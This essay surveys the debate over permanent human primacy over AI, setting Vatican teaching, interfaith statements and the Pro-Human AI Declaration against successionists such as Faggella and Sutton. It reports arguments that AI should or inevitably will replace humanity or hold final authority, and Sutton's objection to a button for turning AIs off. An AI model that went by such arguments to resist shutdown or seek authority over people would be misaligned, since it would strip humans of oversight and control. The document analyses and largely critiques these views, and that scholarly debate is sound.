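# The religious and humanist case for permanent human primacy over AI

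## What permanent human primacy means and whom its defenders oppose

Human primacy is the view that human beings should come before artificial intelligence in worth, authority or survival. Some of its defenders want it to last only until AI meets a condition, such as proven safety. Others want it to be permanent, however capable or even admirable AI becomes. The Vatican's 2025 and 2026 documents, the Pro-Human AI Declaration and humanist writers such as the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel all defend human primacy, but it is not always clear whether they mean the temporary or the permanent version.

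Defenders of permanent human primacy oppose the successionists, who think that AI should, or rightly may, replace humanity as the ruler or inhabitant of the future. The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave the view its name. Its most active advocate is Daniel Faggella, who runs the market research firm Emerj and hosts a podcast on what might come after humanity. According to a WIRED report of June 2025, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, Faggella holds that the moral aim of advanced AI should be a "Worthy Successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself". He calls the opposite hope, that humans or something much like them will stay in charge permanently, the "Eternal Hominid Kingdom". He thinks this hope is a fantasy and would be undesirable even if it were achievable.

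### The case for a successor

Faggella's argument begins with evolution. Life started as what he calls wiggling amino acids and developed through fish with legs into human beings, acquiring love, sonnets and ice cream, which an amino acid could not have known it lacked. He sees no reason why this development should end with humans. In *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, he told the technology journalist John Koetsier that there is presumably as much richness above human life as there is between the amino acid and the human. As an example, he imagines a small piece of quantum computer that experiences a trillion years of bliss in perhaps six hours of clock time, with every human pleasure multiplied a thousandfold in directions for which people have no words. If such goods are possible, a world that permanently keeps AI as a tool gives them up, and Faggella considers their flourishing the great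 moral good.

The argument needs, but does not supply, the premise that a good counts the same whoever enjoys it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has warned about AI for more than a decade, rejects this premise. According to Faggella, Yampolskiy thinks that the experience of a being as far above humans as humans are above earthworms would not count, and that value continues through his own consciousness and his children.

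Humans also cannot examine goods that are beyond their reach, so evidence for those goods is hard to find. People can rank their own lives above an amino acid's because they are judging something lower than themselves, but they cannot judge something higher in the same way. Successionists therefore look for a scale on which the successor would score higher, but the obvious candidates give absurd results at their maximum. Complexity, on one standard mathematical definition, is greatest in random noise, and entropy is greatest in a thin, even cloud of gas. Faggella prefers "potentia", a term he takes from Spinoza and uses for the whole range of powers by which living things persist and act. It avoids these absurd results partly because no one has defined it precisely enough to compute its maximum.

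More moderate sympathisers reply that no exotic scale is needed to judge a successor better than humanity. A forest could be better than it is now by having older trees and more species, and a successor could likewise be better than humanity by being kinder and wiser, which people would recognise when they met it. This is a good reply, but it supports only a successor whose merits humans can see, and does not defend the unseen goods that are central to Faggella's case.

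Faggella does not advocate haste, though his critics sometimes miss this. He told Koetsier that running the first thing that resembles strong AI on a huge number of chips will not automatically produce a worthy successor. He also wants enough coordination between nations to prevent an arms race. His January 2026 conversation with the writer Robert Wright (2026) included a segment on succession scenarios to avoid.

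Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who received the Turing Award in 2025, relies less on the promise of higher goods than on the claim that succession is inevitable. He argued for this in four steps in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. First, no government or other body speaks for humanity as a whole, so no one can decide for it how the world should run. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they will not stop at the human level but go on to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. Fourth, the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power over time.

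The last step of Sutton's argument is weaker than it looks, since the cleverest people do not usually govern the rest, though he could answer that the gaps between humans are tiny compared with the gap between humans and superintelligent AI. The argument depends mostly on its first step. If states could agree to stop, as they have agreed on some other technologies, the conclusion would not follow. Even a sound prediction would not settle what ought to happen.

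Sutton also makes a moral argument. In a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who does the wrong thing. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, he answered that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA. The comparison with children is strongest against permanent control, since good parents let their children go. It is a much weaker argument for replacing humanity, since those parents do not expect their children to kill them and would be right to object.

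The standard accusation against defenders of human primacy is speciesism, which means giving a being more or less weight merely because of its species. The accusation entered the dispute through an argument at a party for Elon Musk's birthday in 2015. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, argued that digital life was the natural next step in evolution and that people should let it run free. When Musk said he worried that it would destroy humanity, Page called him a "speciesist". The word deliberately recalls racism, and the charge is that if silicon minds can think and feel, preferring carbon ones is a prejudice. Musk has since told the story himself and cheerfully accepted the label.

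Others who favour humans reject the charge of speciesism. They may deny that machines feel anything, or say that preferring one's own kind is no more a prejudice than preferring one's own children. But even if the charge is right, it proves less than Page wanted. Avoiding speciesism means not discounting an AI's interests because it is an AI. That gives the AI an equal claim to consideration, but it doesn't give the AI a right to rule or humans a reason to make way for it.

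It is hard to say how many people hold successionist views. Landymore, relying on Price's essay, makes them sound common among industry leaders in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. About a hundred guests attended the Worthy Successor symposium that WIRED described. Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) covers another symposium, held in New York in September 2025. It opens with a dissenter, the former member of Congress Brad Carson, exclaiming that he wants AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing".

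Faggella's own account suggests that the camp is small. He has interviewed nearly a thousand people about AI, mostly executives and mostly about its business uses, and he finds that even those with doctorates in the field rarely entertain the subject. They expect that in twenty years their children will be taking the grandchildren to the family lake house. But the camp's size may matter less than the positions its members hold. In a June 2026 interview that Qureshi summarised, Jasmine Sun, a writer who studies Silicon Valley much as an anthropologist would, said that so few people can build the most advanced AI that their private beliefs carry weight in decisions for everyone. She is troubled that prominent people cannot agree even that humans should stay in control.

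### Two kinds of succession

Some successionists support control successionism, the view that human decisions and judgements should no longer steer the future. Supporters of its mild form think a society might sensibly give work now done by committees to an AI administrator, if engineers could build one that no one can bribe. Supporters of the strong form think humans should leave all large decisions, and perhaps decisions about their own lives, to AI systems acting on their own will.

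Experiential successionism concerns the beings whose joys and sufferings make the world matter. It holds that a universe with no humans or animals, only AIs that have experiences, could be as good as the present one or better. If the AIs had no experiences, nothing could go well for anyone in that universe, which is why Faggella requires a worthy successor to be conscious, among other traits.

A person can hold either view without the other. Humans might live contentedly under machine rule for a million years, like animals in a well-run reserve. That could satisfy a control successionist, and someone who fears only extinction would have no objection. Humans might instead keep full control and choose to die out, having no more children and leaving the planet to their machines. Someone who fears only the loss of control would have no objection to that.

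### What a defender of primacy may be claiming

The defence similarly divides into three claims. The claim about worth is that humans have a value that no AI can cancel, whatever it can do. When this value belongs to every human being regardless of ability, usefulness or achievement, it is usually called human dignity. The claim about authority is that humans should keep the final say, and the claim about survival is that AI should not replace humans. People who hold one of these claims often hold the others and shift between them in a single paragraph, but none entails the others.

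A being can have worth without having authority. A court may appoint a guardian to manage the affairs of a man with advanced dementia. He loses the power to decide but keeps all of his dignity, which is why the guardian must act in his interest. Someone could see humanity as the ward and a wise AI as the guardian. It is just as coherent to hold authority without having superior worth. The citizens of a country do not let tourists vote in its elections, but they need not think a tourist's life is worth less than their own. Similarly, someone could grant a conscious AI full moral status, meaning that it is owed consideration for its own sake, and still deny it the last word on human affairs.

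The essay *why i am not a successionist* defends the survival claim without appealing to objective worth. It opposes replacing humans even with an AI that is "better" by some impartial standard. In the comment thread *There are two moral worldviews*, its author compares the preference for humans to love of one's family. I value my family above yours, but it would be odd to tell you to value mine above yours too. This answers the charge of speciesism, because the preference is no longer presented as a judgment of anyone's merits. But it gives people who lack the preference no reason to oppose replacement, and some of the people building AI lack it.

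Each claim also comes in a permanent form, which has no end date, and a provisional form, which lasts until a stated condition is met. Faggella's account of two researchers shows the difference for the claim about authority. In that account, Yampolskiy wants strict control so that AI remains a tool at most, and gives no date at which that should change. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants international coordination and a human core of values for now, but is open to an eventual, gradual transition to something beyond humanity.

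The survival claim can depend on whether AI is conscious. In *Martin Rees*, Faggella titles an interview with the British astronomer "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside" and reports Rees's belief that humanity is a stepping stone to minds that design their own successors. The worth claim can also be provisional. A cautious person might put human interests first in every conflict until there is good evidence that an AI has interests of its own.

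Permanent and provisional primacy are easy to confuse because they recommend the same things for now. Faggella would like the world to keep humans at the core for a while, with AI as their instrument, before it moves on. He could endorse much of what Bengio would endorse on policy for the next few years. Readers can therefore learn little about an author's position from a call to keep humans in control until the author says what condition, if any, would end that control. If nobody could ever verify that the condition had been met, as with proof that an AI will never do harm, provisional primacy would be permanent in practice.

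A permanent rule against anything beyond the human would need permanent enforcement, and Faggella notes that such tight control risks authoritarianism. Permanent human primacy also raises the question of what the humans who hold it will be like. An essay from the research organisation Forethought argues for handing control to AIs that pursue the good. It observes that human values will drift far over long periods whether or not AI takes over, so the future could become alien to present values even without an AI takeover.

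*why i am not a successionist* accepts that humans will evolve, as they once did from apes, but distinguishes this from a case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, the llamas become clever and morally good, and they then peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The difference is descent, and a defender of permanent primacy can say that the human line should continue, whatever the descendants come to value. The essay's one exception is that a worthy AI successor would be worth building if human extinction were almost certain anyway.

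### A test case

Permanent and provisional primacy differ only once the condition for ending provisional primacy has been met. Suppose that an AI is conscious and is wiser and fairer than any government, and that these facts are well established. Most voters want to give it final authority. This means they could not take the power back at the next election, since otherwise they would still have the last word. Should they be allowed to hand it over?

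The usual reasons for refusal do not apply in this case, because the AI is not dangerous, incompetent or an empty mechanism, and it is not seizing anything. Anyone who still refuses must think that human authority matters for some reason other than its results, and must also explain why a majority may not give away what belongs to it. Consent is a difficulty for both sides, because the minority who voted against, and everyone born afterwards, would live under a ruler they never chose and could not remove. The case bears directly on the authority claim. It does not involve anyone dying or losing their dignity, so a person who cares only about worth or survival could let the vote stand.

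The Forethought essay comes close to answering yes. It argues that a handoff need only be better than the alternative, a future left on its default course, which is likely to fall far short of its potential. It also offers a compromise in which present values would govern nearby space while AIs pursued the greatest value in distant space. Rees, judging by the title of his interview, would step aside once it was certain that the AI was conscious.

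The other answers are inferences. Yampolskiy would presumably refuse, since he wants AI to remain a tool. Bengio might accept, but only if the change came gradually over a long time. Faggella would probably want to know more, because an AI that governed humans fairly forever and did nothing else would only preserve an Eternal Hominid Kingdom.

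## Catholic teaching and other religious statements

The Catholic Church has made the most developed religious case for human primacy, in two documents. *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025) is a Note on how artificial intelligence relates to human intelligence. Two Vatican departments, one responsible for doctrine and the other for culture and education, issued it under Pope Francis. His successor, Leo XIV, signed the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican published the encyclical ten days later. The signing fell on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on industrial work.

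An encyclical is a letter in which a pope applies the gospel to new situations, as a guest explained in WNYC's *Why the pope wants to 'disarm' AI*. It carries more weight than a Note from Vatican departments, although the Note shares in the Church's ordinary teaching because Francis approved it. Neither text is presented as infallible, but Catholics still owe ordinary papal teaching on faith and morals what the Second Vatican Council called a religious submission of mind and will. The philosopher Robert Long (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas and the AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, interprets this rule more loosely, writing that faithful Catholics need not agree with everything in an encyclical. His view is easier to defend for a pope's descriptions of how software works than for the teaching that human worth comes from God, and some of Leo's statements about AI combine both kinds of claim.

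### The argument from worth

Paragraph 9 of the Vatican's Note accepts that AI can outdo people in fields such as data analysis and medical diagnosis, and mentions some researchers' hope that it will one day surpass human intellect. Paragraphs 10 to 12 object to the word "intelligence" for AI. Human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, the emotions and the moral sense, while in AI research the word usually means producing the right output, however the machine arrives at it. The Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's, measures only output. The Vatican therefore concludes that AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, "but not the ability to think".

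In paragraph 34, the Vatican argues that people's worth comes from God, who made them in his image, and not from what they can do. They keep this dignity even when they can do nothing at all, as with an unborn child, an unconscious person or an older person who is suffering. On this view, a machine that outperforms everybody doesn't threaten anyone's worth, as it would if worth depended on ability.

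Persuasion's *What the Pope Is Telling Us* argues against secular humanism that if dignity rests on intelligence or reason, a more intelligent system has a stronger claim to it than humans do. It also argues that the charge of speciesism works only on people who already accept ranking humans and machines on one scale. The first argument is right if dignity increases with intelligence. A secular humanist could instead treat reason as a threshold above which everyone counts equally, so greater intelligence would give a machine no advantage. But a machine might still cross that threshold and count as much as a person.

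The religious version has a similar difficulty. The Vatican calls intelligence an essential aspect of how God made humans in his image, which seems to make worth depend on ability again. It answers in paragraph 15 that the capacity for understanding belongs to human nature "whether exercised well or poorly". A man in a coma therefore still has a rational nature, though he cannot currently use it. But the argument from worth does not settle whether a machine could ever have such a nature.

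Christian tradition already includes creatures more intelligent than humans. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian whose thought underlies much of the Note, held that angels far exceed people in intellect and in one respect bear God's image more perfectly, but he did not conclude that people matter less. His view of angels supports the Vatican's point that humans keep their dignity even if other beings are more capable. That point is still compatible with another being having as much worth as humans, or more. To place humans above AI, the Vatican has to add that AI is merely a product of human intelligence (35) and that people must never ascribe undue worth to it (106).

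### The argument from responsibility

Having dignity does not give someone authority. The Vatican's own examples of people with full dignity include an unborn child and an unconscious patient, who make no decisions. The case for keeping humans in charge therefore needs a different argument, which the Vatican bases on responsibility.

The Vatican describes a moral agent as someone who decides freely and accepts the consequences (paragraph 39). It holds that only humans, not machines, are moral agents, because only humans have a conscience that can recognise the good and seek it. When a system that learns and changes produces a bad result, it can be hard to find out who is to blame, so the Vatican says ultimate responsibility for decisions that rely on AI should rest with human decision-makers (paragraph 44). It applies the same reasoning to weapons, repeating Francis's demand that no machine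 should ever choose to take a human life (paragraph 100).

Even if only humans can answer for a decision, it does not follow that humans must make it. In paragraph 46 the Vatican says that people who follow an AI's results remain responsible for the power they have delegated, so delegation does not by itself abolish responsibility. A hospital board that installs a diagnostic system and never overrules it can answer for having installed it, but nobody answers for an individual patient's diagnosis. The argument works only if each serious decision, and not merely the decision to delegate, should be made by a person who could have decided otherwise. That is plausible for a prison sentence but much less so for the timing of traffic lights.

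The person behind the decision may also be responsible in name only. The Vatican admits that people sometimes cannot reconstruct how a system reached its answer, and that human control may diminish as systems learn more independently (45). An official who signs a judgment he cannot follow takes the blame for a decision he did not really make. The Vatican asks for transparent algorithms and for accountability at every stage. Where transparency is impossible, the argument seems to imply that people should make the decision themselves, even if the machine would make fewer mistakes. Someone who cares mainly about results will object to accepting the extra mistakes.

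In paragraph 110 of the encyclical, Leo denies that technical power confers a right to govern. This does not refute Richard Sutton's prediction that the most intelligent beings will end up with the power, but it implies that they would not be entitled to it. The principle also applies to people, so a company that built the world's most powerful AI would gain no greater claim to rule by doing so.

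### Authority as stewardship

If ability gives no right to govern, human ability gives none either. The Vatican does not claim that it does, and treats human authority over the world as a commission from God. According to paragraphs 24 and 25 of the Note, God calls human beings to "till" and "keep" the earth, in the words of Genesis, and to use their intelligence to develop it in line with his plan. In this view, humans are stewards who manage the earth for its owner.

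In paragraph 97 the Vatican insists that created things have value beyond their usefulness, and rejects the "distorted anthropocentrism" of those who want to extract everything they can from the world. Human primacy in this sense is a form of stewardship. It ranks humans above their tools but also makes them answerable for everything else, so a firm could not use it to justify draining a river to cool its computers.

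Stewardship also gives the Church an answer to the test case of a majority that votes to hand final authority to a wise and benevolent AI. The difficulty there was explaining why people may not give away their own authority. In the Catholic view, that authority belongs to God, and humans are stewards who may accept as much help as they like but may not give the authority away. This answer is strong for those who believe in God and has no force for anyone else, and even believers might wonder whether God would object to a better steward.

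The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* has a more serious objection to handing authority to AI than the risk of poor management. Paragraphs 104 and 105 describe people who look to AI for meaning, or treat it as an "Other" greater than themselves with which to share their responsibilities, and call the substitution of a human artefact for God idolatry. Since people made the artefact from their own words, they would be worshipping themselves. This criticism fits some of the more rapturous talk about superintelligence, but it applies less well to a voter who wants an honest administrator and has no wish to worship it.

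### How permanent is this primacy?

Leo's wording sets no end date. He uses "always" in paragraph 97, and in paragraph 126 he applies the phrase "never be replaced or surpassed" to what is human. He probably means that nothing can take humanity's place or exceed its worth. He can hardly mean that no machine will surpass people at any task, because the Vatican had accepted in 2025 that some already do. Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, also sets no time limit when he writes about authority. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he sees a moral imperative to ensure that AI never becomes humanity's master.

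The arguments from worth, responsibility and stewardship do not depend on AI being dangerous, either, so in that respect they support permanent human primacy rather than a precaution against unsafe AI. The Vatican does think the possible threat to humanity's survival deserves serious attention (101), but it finds the misuse of AI by malicious people more pressing (102).

It is less clear that the reasons justify a "never". Paragraph 31 of the Note says that AI has "inherent limitations", works within logic and mathematics, and has no body through which to grow up and gather experience. But paragraph 32 says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which suggests that a later model might. Some of the stated reasons also appear temporary, since engineers can put an AI in a robot with cameras and touch sensors and let it learn from what happens to it.

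In a footnote, the Vatican writes that even if a future AI with general abilities appeared truly intelligent, it "would still remain functional in nature". This removes most of the ambiguity, because "currently" can then be read as describing what machines can imitate, and the inherent limit as describing what they are. That makes the position consistent, but it also means that no AI performance could count as evidence against it. The claim that human primacy is permanent depends on whether the underlying philosophical view about minds is correct.

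The encyclical has the same tension in adjacent paragraphs. In paragraph 98 Leo warns that any statement about AI may quickly become outdated, and that basic facts about the systems' internal representations and processes are still unknown. In paragraph 99 he states that AI systems "do not undergo experiences", feel neither joy nor pain, and have no moral conscience. Long, who is not a Catholic, points out that paragraph 99 seems to describe the language models of 2026, whereas paragraph 233 also covers every future machine. There Leo says that no computational system, "however sophisticated", can create a conscience that tells good from evil.

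Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gently questioned this confidence at the encyclical's launch. His team studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, and he reported finding internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", though he said he did not know what this meant. The finding is weak evidence of feeling, since a system can have a state that functions like fear without feeling afraid. Still, a reader of paragraph 98 would expect discoveries like this, even though paragraph 99 does not allow for them.

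The two paragraphs are compatible if Leo had general grounds for thinking that no machine could have an inner life, whatever researchers find in it. A person may similarly know that a portrait is not in pain without knowing the chemistry of the paint. But Leo does not give such grounds. The National Catholic Register's *No, AI Isn’t Conscious. But Saying So Invites Further Discernment*, a sympathetic commentary, regrets the omission and suggests reasons he might have given, including the doctrine that God directly creates each human soul. First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?* is more critical of the encyclical as a whole, but praises its account of what AI is as a guide for the faithful "in all times and places". That praise may be too strong, since the account follows a warning that such statements quickly become outdated.

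### If a machine had a soul

Catholic philosophers have added their own arguments. Philip Larrey told a conference that only God can create a soul and that an immortal soul distinguishes humans from all other beings (Catholic World Report, *DePaul University conference on Pope Leo draws conversation about AI, human dignity*, 2026). Edmund Lazzari's *Does AI Have a Soul?* (2025) draws on Aquinas to argue that AI lacks genuine abstraction and intentionality. Abstraction is the ability to grasp what all triangles have in common, not just sort pictures of them, and intentionality is the way a thought is about something. Followers of Aquinas hold that only an immaterial intellect can abstract, so on their view AI will never gain understanding by getting better at sorting.

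Brian Cutter, in *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, disagrees from within the same tradition. He teaches at the University of Notre Dame, a Catholic institution, and contributed to a book by Gaudet, Herzfeld and colleagues, a group of scholars whom the Vatican convened and whose work the Note cites. Cutter assumes that humans have immaterial souls and that engineers will one day build an AI that matches human abilities and has much the same abstract organisation as a human brain. He argues that we should have at least middling confidence, above roughly a quarter, that such an AI would have a soul, but that our confidence should not be much higher.

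Cutter replies to the point about God's creative power that parents do not make their child's soul either. They bring about the right physical conditions, and on the usual Catholic account God creates the soul. Programmers might do the same as parents. Cutter takes this idea from Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that the builders of thinking machines would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates". So Larrey and Cutter can both accept that only God creates souls, but that premise does not settle whether God would give one to a machine.

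In his main argument, Cutter imagines aliens made of green goo who speak, govern themselves and produce art. He argues that if humans have souls, it would be rash to dismiss the possibility that the aliens do too. Like the aliens, an AI of the kind he describes resembles us in these ways and differs from us in what it is made of. Anyone who grants that the aliens might have souls but denies this of the AI must name something souls require that the aliens have and the AI lacks.

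Followers of Aquinas can reply that the aliens would be organisms and the computer would not. For them, a soul makes a living body a single organism, whereas an artefact is a set of parts that somebody has assembled for a purpose. I think this is their best reply, but it also requires that only an organism can receive a rational soul, and Cutter's other argument gives some reason to doubt that. He conjectures that a soul comes to any body fit to work with one. A rock is unfit because it couldn't give a soul a detailed picture of its surroundings or a way to express thoughts. A human body can do both, and it also stores memories for the soul to reason with. These abilities all depend on how a body is organised, so a machine could have them.

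Cutter takes seriously a doubt about whether an AI with a soul could have free will. Digital computers give the same output whenever they start in the same state with the same input, and a soul with free choice might need more latitude than that. He describes a possible experiment to test for a soul. Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain AI has a soul and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance that two physically identical copies would ever behave differently. If the copies always match, the probability of a soul falls to one in three. If they ever diverge and we can exclude a physical cause, the AI almost certainly has a soul. The numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows that someone who believes in souls can treat the question as open to evidence.

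The consequences for human primacy would depend on which capacities the machine had. If it were conscious, as many animals are, but had no rational soul, people would owe it consideration, and the Vatican's description of AI as "a tool, not a person" (59) would no longer settle how they may treat it. The argument from responsibility would still hold, because a creature can suffer without being able to take responsibility for a decision. If the machine had a rational soul with freedom and a conscience, that argument would fail too. Cutter asks whether people could permissibly create such a being for use as an instrument, and whether designing it to enjoy the work would make this better or worse. He also raises the possibility that superintelligent machines would have souls of a higher grade than ours. Stewardship would then be the only remaining argument for human authority, and it would hold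 only if God had given that office to humans alone.

A reader commenting on Long's essay concludes that if machines might have souls, the Church should presumably forbid people to make them, since it opposes human cloning and in vitro fertilisation. Catholics may find this conclusion more natural. Such a ban would preserve human primacy by preventing those machines from existing.

### Is human nature fixed?

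Sigal Samuel objects in her Vox article that religious teaching of this kind treats human nature as fixed, when people have always changed themselves and may reasonably want to continue. She wants a new humanism that allows for this. The Note gives her objection some support, because it criticises transhumanists, who seek to enhance humans through technology, and posthumanists, who look to a stage beyond humanity, for treating the body as an obstacle rather than part of who a person is.

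Leo agrees in paragraphs 127 and 128 that people are called beyond themselves, but he says they get there through grace, God's free help, rather than through engineering. An Orthodox response republished by Orthodoxy in America calls his reply striking and recognises in it an intuition of the Orthodox tradition, which speaks of theosis, a lifelong growth into the likeness of God. The response also reasonably questions whether the drive to build AI has as much to do with transhumanism as Leo supposes.

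The reply refutes the objection in its simplest form, because a teaching that promises people a share in the life of God implies that they are unfinished. It does not address Samuel's more practical concern. A woman who wants an implant to sharpen her failing memory, and then make it better than it was at twenty, learns from these paragraphs that no implant will bring her holiness, but not at what point she should stop.

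### Beyond the Catholic Church

In October 2025, Christian and Jewish leaders signed a joint statement on AI at a summit in Rome. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* lists Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Rabbi David Bashevkin among the signatories. The Catholic scholars Ryan Anderson and Carter Snead also signed, according to the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead* (2025). Like the Vatican, the signatories start from the belief that humans are made in the image of God. They derive dignity, rights and a duty of stewardship from this belief, and they want AI to be and remain under human control.

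The signatories take two positions on how long human primacy should last. They call for a provisional ban on building superintelligence, to last until there is agreement that it is safe, that people can control it and that the public at large wants it. Their next sentence is unconditional: "Only by remaining a tool for humans can AI truly serve humanity." The two positions are compatible if the ban covers building superintelligence and the rule about tools covers its place afterwards. On that reading, even a safe superintelligence that the public wanted would have to stay under human control, and quoting only the first sentence would make the signatories look like supporters of provisional primacy. Participants at a summit in Athens reaffirmed the statement around the time of Leo's encyclical, according to the National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles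 to Action*.

The nearest equivalent with wider religious backing is the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life drew up in 2020 with the Italian government and technology companies. Representatives of several faiths, including Buddhists and Hindus, signed it in Hiroshima in July 2024, and Muslim and Jewish leaders have also joined. Catholic News Service's *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development* reports that Francis asked religious leaders to show the world that they were united in protecting human dignity. Christian Today's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* lists the Call's principles as transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability and privacy. But someone could accept all six and still hope that AI will one day govern. A stronger common text might be hard to write.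 Muslims could base one on the Quran's description of humans as God's deputies on earth, which is close to stewardship, but Buddhists do not believe in a creator who could have appointed humans to that role.

Some religious thinkers welcome the transformation that Leo distrusts. The best known is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who died in 1955. He thought evolution had moved from matter to life and from life to thought. He also thought that human minds, increasingly linked by technology, were converging on a final unity in God, which he called the Omega Point. The Vatican issued a warning about his writings in 1962, though Francis cited him with approval in 2015. The American theologian Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister, has extended his thought to AI, which she regards as part of the same evolution and thinks religion should help direct.

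Teilhard, like Daniel Faggella, describes a long ascent from simple matter to minds beyond our own. He was not an early successionist, however, because in his account the persons who unite become more fully themselves and machines do not replace them. Like Samuel, he rejects a fixed human nature, but he expects human beings to be present at the end.

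## Campaigns to keep humans in control

Walter Kim and Ryan Anderson, who signed the Christian and Jewish statement in Rome, have also endorsed a broader political one, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute published on 4 March 2026. The institute, a think tank, has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014. Hardin (2026) reports in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* that a coalition wrote the text over several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it.

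Its supporters rarely agree on other issues. They include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also endorsed it. The signatories committed to less than the headlines suggest, because they agreed only with the "spirit" of 33 principles, and only the institute signed the preamble.

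The explicit objection to replacing humanity appears only in that preamble, not in the 33 principles. The institute describes a "race to replace", in which machines take over from people as carers and companions and then in most jobs and decisions. It adds that an "influential fringe" wants to alter or replace humanity itself, a description that covers successionists and many transhumanists. A person could endorse all 33 principles without taking a position on whether humans should survive for ever, although human control presumably requires that some humans exist.

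### A control rule with no end date

The coalition's first principle, "Human Control Is Non-Negotiable", is that humanity must remain in control and that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI. The coalition attaches no date or condition to this. It also wants a ban on developing superintelligence, but only until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and strong public support for doing so.

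The Rome signatories combined the same two demands, and here too the control rule would outlast the ban. The word "controllably" in the declaration links the two, because it means the ban could be lifted only for a superintelligence that humans would still control. If researchers proved that a superintelligence would always act well but that nobody could overrule it, the ban would stay in force because the system would be safe but not controllable.

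Another principle may make the ban permanent in practice. It requires humans to have the capacity, not just the authority, to "understand, guide, proscribe, and override" AI systems. The wording leaves open how much they must understand. People might manage to understand enough to supervise, as a minister supervises engineers whose equations she cannot follow, but they may never be able to follow the reasoning of a mind far beyond their own.

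In the test case where a majority votes to give a wise AI final authority, a voter could argue that the principles permit this as delegation. But someone who delegates a power can take it back, and the principles require that humans always be able to override AI, so they rule out the handover. It is doubtful that everyone who endorsed them intended this. The endorsers include Roman Yampolskiy, who wants AI to remain a tool, and Yoshua Bengio, who is open to a gradual transition to something beyond humanity. Both can call human control non-negotiable because both oppose giving it up now.

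### Is permanent human rule a lock-in?

The coalition says under the heading "Avoid Societal Lock-In" that AI development must not severely limit humanity's future options or irreversibly limit its agency over its future. This principle appears with others on concentration of power, next to demands for democratic consent, so it is probably about companies and governments that entrench themselves. But its wording also supports an objection to the coalition's first principle. If humans must always govern, no later generation may choose to live under something better, which limits its options.

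The natural reply is that people who keep control can still hand it over later, whereas they may never get it back once they give it up. *Would I Press the AI Button?* (Fondacaro, 2026) summarises a column in which Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* imagined a button that would bring new cures and cheap energy but permanently end human control. Klein was inclined not to press it.

Suppose, as a rough calculation, that AI rule has a 90 per cent chance of being better than human rule for the next 10,000 years and a 10 per cent chance of being a disaster, and that fifty years of study would reveal which. By waiting, people would lose fifty years of benefits in the good case, an expected loss of 45 years' worth, but avoid the disaster in the bad case. Waiting is better if the disaster would be worse than losing 450 years of benefits, as human extinction surely would be.

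But waiting is worth so much in this example only because people may hand over control after the fifty years. If a permanent rule forbids that whatever they learn, they avoid the disaster but lose all the benefits. The reply therefore supports provisional primacy, perhaps for a very long time. It supports permanent primacy only for someone who thinks AI rule could never be better, or that losing self-government would outweigh any benefits.

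John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) offers a better model for defending permanence. Mill argued that the law should not let a man sell himself into slavery, because the principle of freedom cannot require that he be free to give up his freedom. By the same reasoning, a permanent ban on ceding control to AI may protect all other choices for everyone born later. The argument assumes that life under a good AI ruler would be like slavery. A critic might instead compare it to life under an old constitution that no living citizen voted for and few could hope to amend.

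### "No AI Personhood"

Under the principle on personhood, governments must not grant AI systems legal personhood, meaning legal rights and duties of their own, and developers should not design AI systems "such that they deserve personhood". The ban on legal personhood has a practical justification that does not depend on AI's inner nature. Companies are already legal persons, and if a bank could make its trading software one too, it might leave the software liable for the losses. The coalition separately objects to using AI as a liability shield.

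The second half of the principle would be pointless unless an AI could deserve personhood. Pope Leo would not need it, since he denies that any computational system could have a conscience. The drafters leave the possibility open. When critics of permanent primacy ask how it could be just to keep a conscious being as a tool, the drafters answer that nobody should make one. This is a strong answer to that question, because a being that never exists suffers no injustice. Daniel Faggella would still object, since what he calls a worthy successor must be conscious, and the principle would prevent anyone from building it.

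The principle would be difficult to follow, however, because it includes no test for which designs engineers should avoid. Developers also train AI systems without specifying what goes on inside them, so a system might develop feelings that nobody intended.

The drafters do not say what should happen then. Read literally, the first half would still apply, and the law would deny personhood to a being that deserved it. The law could protect the being in other ways, as it forbids cruelty to dogs without making them persons. But this being, unlike a dog, might ask to leave its owner or keep its earnings, and the law would have to settle whether its makers could delete it, copy it a thousand times or put it to work. Another principle, that AI should not claim experiences it lacks, is a sensible rule against chatbots that feign affection, but it might make such a being harder to notice. A cautious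 company might comply by training its models never to claim any experience, which would remove one of the few signs, admittedly a weak one, that the company had made something it should not have.

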